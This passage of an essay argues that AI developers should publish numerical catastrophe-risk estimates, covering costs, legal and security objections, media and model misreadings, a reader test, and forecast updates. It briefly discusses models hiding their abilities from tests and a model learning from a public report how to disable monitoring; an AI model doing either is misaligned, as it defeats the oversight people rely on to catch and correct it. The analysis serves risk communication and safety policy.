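Readers can check these figures against one another. The two group averages, 7 and 73, have a mean of 40, and the two cases in the second paragraph also give about 40 (0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × 1,000). The last paragraph implies that the staff see about a 4% chance that the tests will catch a model hiding something, because today's estimate has to be the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities. If they thought the chance was 20%, their published estimate should already be about 116 in 100,000.

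Outsiders make such checks when they are given something to check. One reader of Anthropic's April 2026 risk update noticed that a formula in a footnote seemed to give the probability that an event would not happen, when the staff had meant the probability that it would.

### What each part costs

| Part | What it adds | What it costs the developer | Could a developer supply it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
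| Event, period and scope | Readers know which disasters count, and whose models | Staff have to agree on a death toll and dates | Yes |
| Central estimate | A figure to weigh against benefits | A panel, some training and two rounds of estimates | Yes, on weak evidence |
| Range | The possible size of the error | Critics will quote the top of the range | Yes |
| Confidence | The reason the range is wide | Staff have to admit what they don't know | Yes |
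| Main assumption | The best place to attack the argument | Staff have to estimate the chance that their own case fails | Only roughly |
| Dissent | The size of the disagreement and the reason for it | The company publishes a figure it may think is wrong | Yes |
| Comparison | A sense of scale | A weak figure may look as solid as its neighbours | Yes |
| What would change the estimate | A commitment made before the result is known | Staff can't easily explain away a bad result | Only where they have planned the tests |

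Most of the work comes before assembling and testing the statement. Sam Bowman, who led Anthropic's first risk report, said in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the report took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people. Staff spent most of the last several months gathering information, such as who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. If twelve panellists each spent two days on the elicitation, it would add 24 person-days.

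Developers also already have much of the reviewers' dissent. An internal team that had not written the first report checked its facts and published a critique alongside it, as did METR. Both accepted the conclusion but disagreed with some of the framing. Twelve weeks after the August 2026 report, METR published in a separate document its view that the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Two sentences on the reviewers' main disagreement would fit beside the rating, provided the developer let the reviewers write them.

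The main assumption is the hardest part to supply. Bowman explained that Anthropic chose the name "risk report" because "safety case" implies, in other industries, rigorous methods based on decades of failure statistics. Nobody has such statistics for models that hide their abilities. The 3% in the example is therefore the least well-supported number in the statement, and it accounts for three quarters of the total. A developer should publish this number even if its weak support is embarrassing, because a reader who thinks the chance is 10% can then calculate a new total of about 109 in 100,000.

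### Objections to publishing it

A developer's lawyers may fear that someone will read the figure aloud in court after a disaster, and some evidence supports this fear. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases in which a company had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. The analysis did not protect the company and tended to raise the damages that jurors awarded.

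However, the phrase "very low but not negligible" also shows that a company knew about the risk, and a court can order it to hand over any figures its staff wrote down privately. Anthropic already warns of catastrophe in a document with serious legal consequences. The prospectus for its first public sale of shares cautions investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, 2026). Publishing an estimate would still carry some legal risk, which lawmakers could reduce. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise leave the hazard in place. A similar rule could protect estimates that a developer published in good faith.

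The statement could also help attackers. An attacker can do very little with a total of 40 in 100,000, but could learn from a breakdown by pathway which safeguard is weakest. For misalignment, the attacker might be a model that has read the report. In August, Anthropic's staff described some weaknesses in their monitoring, including simple ways to disable it. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5 and Model 2 did not mention these when staff asked them to guess the system's most important weaknesses. Later models may be able to read about them, because the report is public.

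The developer can publish the total and share the breakdown only with reviewers. When Anthropic removed passages from its first report, it showed them to METR and the internal review team and asked both whether the removals were appropriate. Readers would have to trust the reviewers about the breakdown, but they would have the total, which they don't have now.

The objection about context is the strongest of the three, because a news headline has already dropped the context from such an estimate. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported the personal view of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company. His estimate concerned AI in general, including systems that nobody has built yet, and according to The Straits Times it covered the next decade. The headline gives no time limit, and a hurried reader could mistake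 the figure for Anthropic's estimate of the danger from its current models, which the company rates as low.

Reporters would cut a developer's own figure out of its context too. The example therefore puts the number, the dates, the models and the death toll in one sentence, so that anyone who quotes the whole sentence quotes all four. If Anthropic withholds its figure, reporters can still quote a probability from someone there, but only an employee's personal estimate, which the company has not defined, reviewed or presented with a range.

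### How people have misread the ratings

Words lose their context just as easily. In December 2025, Reuters ran the headline "OpenAI warns new models pose 'high' cybersecurity risk". OpenAI had written that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level of *capability* in its Preparedness Framework, for example by building working attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws. It also described safeguards meant to limit the risk. The headline put "high" in lowercase, which removed the main sign that it was a defined level.

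In February 2026, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) described Anthropic's view of the sabotage risk as "low, but not negligible", although Anthropic had written "very low". When Axios reported the rise to "low" six months later, anyone who relied on both articles would have seen "low" each time.

Coverage of the August change also misreported what the rating measured. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described two categories of risk, one for catastrophic harms such as biological weapons and another for "smaller hazards", and put the raised rating in the second. In Anthropic's report, misalignment is the first of two threat models for autonomous AI, and the rating is for the chance of catastrophic harm from it. The mistake is understandable, because Anthropic defines the danger as tampering that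 raises the risk of much greater harm later, and the reporter seems to have kept only the tampering. Three days later, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated the "smaller hazards" description and SiliconANGLE's wrong month for the cybersecurity disclosures. A definition that began with the million deaths would have been harder to misread.

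Other reporters described the change correctly but gave it too much attention. The Next Web noted that most coverage led with the misalignment rating, although The Next Web itself considered the eleven months without biological filters the most serious matter in the document. A one-word change is easy to put in a headline, but figures for each danger would at least have let reporters see which had grown most.

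### How machines misread them

Many people now read a language model's summary of a 186-page report instead of the report itself. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. The summary in OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) gives concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity as the reason Anthropic will not release Model 2. Anthropic had told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them. The summary joined two true facts, the raised rating and the unreleased model, with a "due to" that Anthropic had not supplied. A model that summarises search results might also report satire as fact. For example, "The Artifice", a satirical column at AI Weekly, describes an eight-tier Anthropic risk scale that does not exist.

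Models and people also attach different percentages to terms such as "maybe", "probably" and "almost certain". Mayank Kejriwal of the USC Information Sciences Institute and colleagues compared the two, and one of the researchers wrote in Fortune (2026) that the models often failed to match people.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares the numbers that 19 models gave to eleven expressions of probability with pooled results from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but gave most of them higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. A model that described an even chance as "possible" would therefore lead a typical reader to underestimate it. The models also gave "unlikely" a higher number than people did, so a typical reader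 would also underestimate a danger that a model called "unlikely".

The researchers then gave each model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching phrase, and asked separately what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 points. Four smaller models did worse than if they had answered 50 every time. An error of 4.5 points hardly matters for a 60% chance of rain, but it is more than a hundred times the example's probability of 40 in 100,000. The errors may be smaller near zero, but this test could not show that because the answers were whole numbers, so 0.04% would have had to become 0 or 1.

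No single correction would fix this for every model. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected people's numerical readings of 115 expressions and used them to predict from a model's hedges whether its answers were right. The predictions beat chance in seven of eight tests but were often worse than those of standard methods. They improved when the researchers worked out separate values for each model. A developer can't know which model a reader will use, so it should write something any model can copy exactly, such as "40 in 100,000". A model may replace "low" with a word that means something different.

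### The reader test

All these misreadings happened after publication, when a correction reaches few of the people who saw the mistake. A developer can find many such misreadings beforehand by showing readers a draft and asking what they think the probability is.

Before the test, the staff write down which answers they will count as correct. For the example, they might accept anything within a factor of three of the central estimate, which is 13 to 120 in 100,000. This step is useful on its own, because the staff cannot do it for a sentence such as "the risk is low" without deciding what "low" means.

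The staff then recruit about 200 people who have never seen the statement. After these readers finish the text, the staff remove it so that nobody can copy the number, set a short unrelated task, and then ask for the probability. Half the readers fill in "__ in 100,000" and half fill in "1 in __". If the two groups' typical answers are far apart, the question's format is influencing the answers. All the readers also choose from a list the event that the probability refers to, and say whether that event is more or less likely than a deadly pandemic and than a large asteroid impact.

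A reasonable pass has three requirements:

- at least 160 of the 200 give a probability inside the band;
- at least 160 choose the right event;
- no more than ten answer zero or less than one in a million, since those readers have taken the event to be practically impossible.

The 80% standard is demanding but not unrealistic. With ordinary probabilities, readers who saw numbers gave interpretations within the official band 69% of the time in Mandel and Irwin's experiment and 82% of the time in Wintle and colleagues' experiment. If 160 of 200 answers are correct, the true rate among similar readers is probably between 74% and 85%.

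If the draft fails, the staff can usually tell from the wrong answers what to fix. Many answers of exactly 50% mean that people did not understand the number. Answers near 300 in 100,000 mean that they remembered the top of the range, which should then come later or in smaller type. If readers think the figure covers all AI companies, the words "our models" are too far from the number. The staff revise the text and test it on 200 new people, because the first group has already learned what it means.

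Repeated testing raises the chance that a draft passes by luck. If only 75% of readers understand a draft, it has about a 6% chance of scoring 80% in one round and about a one in four chance of doing so at least once in five rounds. The developer should therefore test the version that passes on one more sample of new readers, and publish that result along with the number of earlier attempts.

The staff should also test whether people understand the statement when they read only a summary of it. They can ask several language models and a few journalists for 50-word summaries, then show each summary to new readers who have not seen the original. A standard of 60% might be fair here, since the developer does not control what others write. The board needs a separate test, because three of the directors who have to act on the statement could misunderstand it even if 200 members of the public understood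 it perfectly. There are few enough directors to ask every one.

A survey of this length costs a few hundred dollars per round, very little compared with six months of staff time. It can show whether readers understand the estimate as the staff meant it, but not whether 40 in 100,000 is the right estimate.

### Reporting a change

In early 2025, astronomers had to explain a probability that kept changing. They had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. By late January, they put the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 at more than 1%. Their estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February and fell to 0.004% within a week.

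The asteroid's impact probability changed because astronomers learned more about its course, which stayed the same. Early observations showed that it could be anywhere along a long strip on the day, and the Earth covered a small part of that strip. If every position was equally likely and the strip was 1.27 million kilometres long, the Earth's width of about 12,700 kilometres gave a 1% chance of impact. When new observations cut the strip to 400,000 kilometres with the Earth still inside, the chance rose to about 3%. Then the strip shrank until it no longer included the Earth, and the danger disappeared. The European Space Agency had warned in January that such probabilities often rise before they fall to zero, so the rise did not look like a mistake.

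That warning did not mean the agency expected the number to rise on average. An honest probability of 1% has at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 3%, because today's figure must equal the average of the values it could later take. Likewise, if a developer's staff expect to give the same models a worse rating in six months, they already have a reason to give it now.

A developer's case is harder to explain because its models change between reports, while the astronomers were following one rock. A new figure should therefore come with a list of what moved it, much as a company's accounts explain a change in profit. In this invented example, the estimate doubles:

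| Cause of the change | Effect, in 100,000 | Running total, in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Last published estimate | | 40 |
| New evidence about the old models and safeguards | +30 | 70 |
| More capable models | +50 | 120 |
| Better safeguards | −40 | 80 |

The second row matters most to anyone deciding whether to trust the developer, because it shows that the last estimate was too low. Anthropic made a similar correction in August, when it revised its February rating for known biological weapons after finding that filters had been off. A change in the definition of the event, like the one Anthropic made between February and April, also needs a row.

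A developer may eventually have to explain why something it called improbable has happened. In *When unlikely outcomes occur*, Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark (2019) tested how much people still trust a forecaster afterwards. Forecasters lost the least credibility when they had given a number, whether it was a single figure or a range. Jenkins and Harris (2021) later found that forecasters also kept more credibility with positive wording, such as "there is a chance", than with wording that pointed towards the event not happening. This agrees with Collins and Mandel's results. Together, the two studies give a developer a self-interested reason to write "a chance of 40 in 100,000" instead of "very unlikely".

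Those experiments concerned events that were unlikely in the everyday sense, with probabilities such as 20%. A rare catastrophe would be stronger evidence that the forecast was wrong. If a reader gives a 90% chance that a forecaster's 20% is right and a 10% chance that the real figure is 60%, the reader should raise the chance that the forecaster was wrong to 25% after the event happens. For a forecast of 40 in 100,000, the reader might allow a 10% chance that the real figure is 1 in 50. After the event, the chance that the forecaster was wrong is then about 85%. A developer would therefore deserve to lose most of the credibility it lost after a catastrophe. Giving numbers protects its credibility mainly after smaller incidents, when people may wrongly treat "very low" as a promise that nothing would go wrong.

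### Statements about future models

The assembled statement covers one year and the models that exist at its start, but developers also want to reassure readers about what comes next. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic for offering such reassurance in its April 2026 update on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had written that they needed to speed up their work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that they saw an achievable path.

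Greenblatt did not think that Anthropic or anyone else had an "achievable" way to keep risk "low" if AI progressed as fast as the company expected. Greenblatt took "achievable" to mean more than 10% likely to work, and "low" to mean that the company would impose less than a 2% existential risk in total, as a reasonable evaluator would judge it in advance. Greenblatt thought Anthropic would probably avoid an existential catastrophe, but only after taking a considerable risk. Greenblatt also believed that many employees, including some who worked on the report, privately agreed, and argued that saying nothing about the future would be better than describing it inaccurately.

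One of the report's authors replied that the sentence was meant to cover only the alignment failures found in Mythos Preview, and in April Anthropic narrowed it to an achievable path to "significant improvement" on at least those. The edit made the sentence more accurate, and the company deserves credit for replying quickly. But the new sentence no longer addresses whether the company can keep the total risk low, so Greenblatt's question remains unanswered.

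Greenblatt is right that a vague reassurance is worse than silence, but a developer that keeps building more capable models is already acting on some forecast. It could publish that forecast in the same form as the rest of the statement, such as "We think there is a 60% chance that our yearly estimate will stay below 100 in 100,000 until the end of 2030." The 60% is invented, and if a real panel disagreed widely about it, the developer should print each member's answer. Readers could then accept that this year's risk is 40 in 100,000 and still agree with Greenblatt about the years ahead, since a 2% risk is 2,000 in 100,000, fifty times as much.
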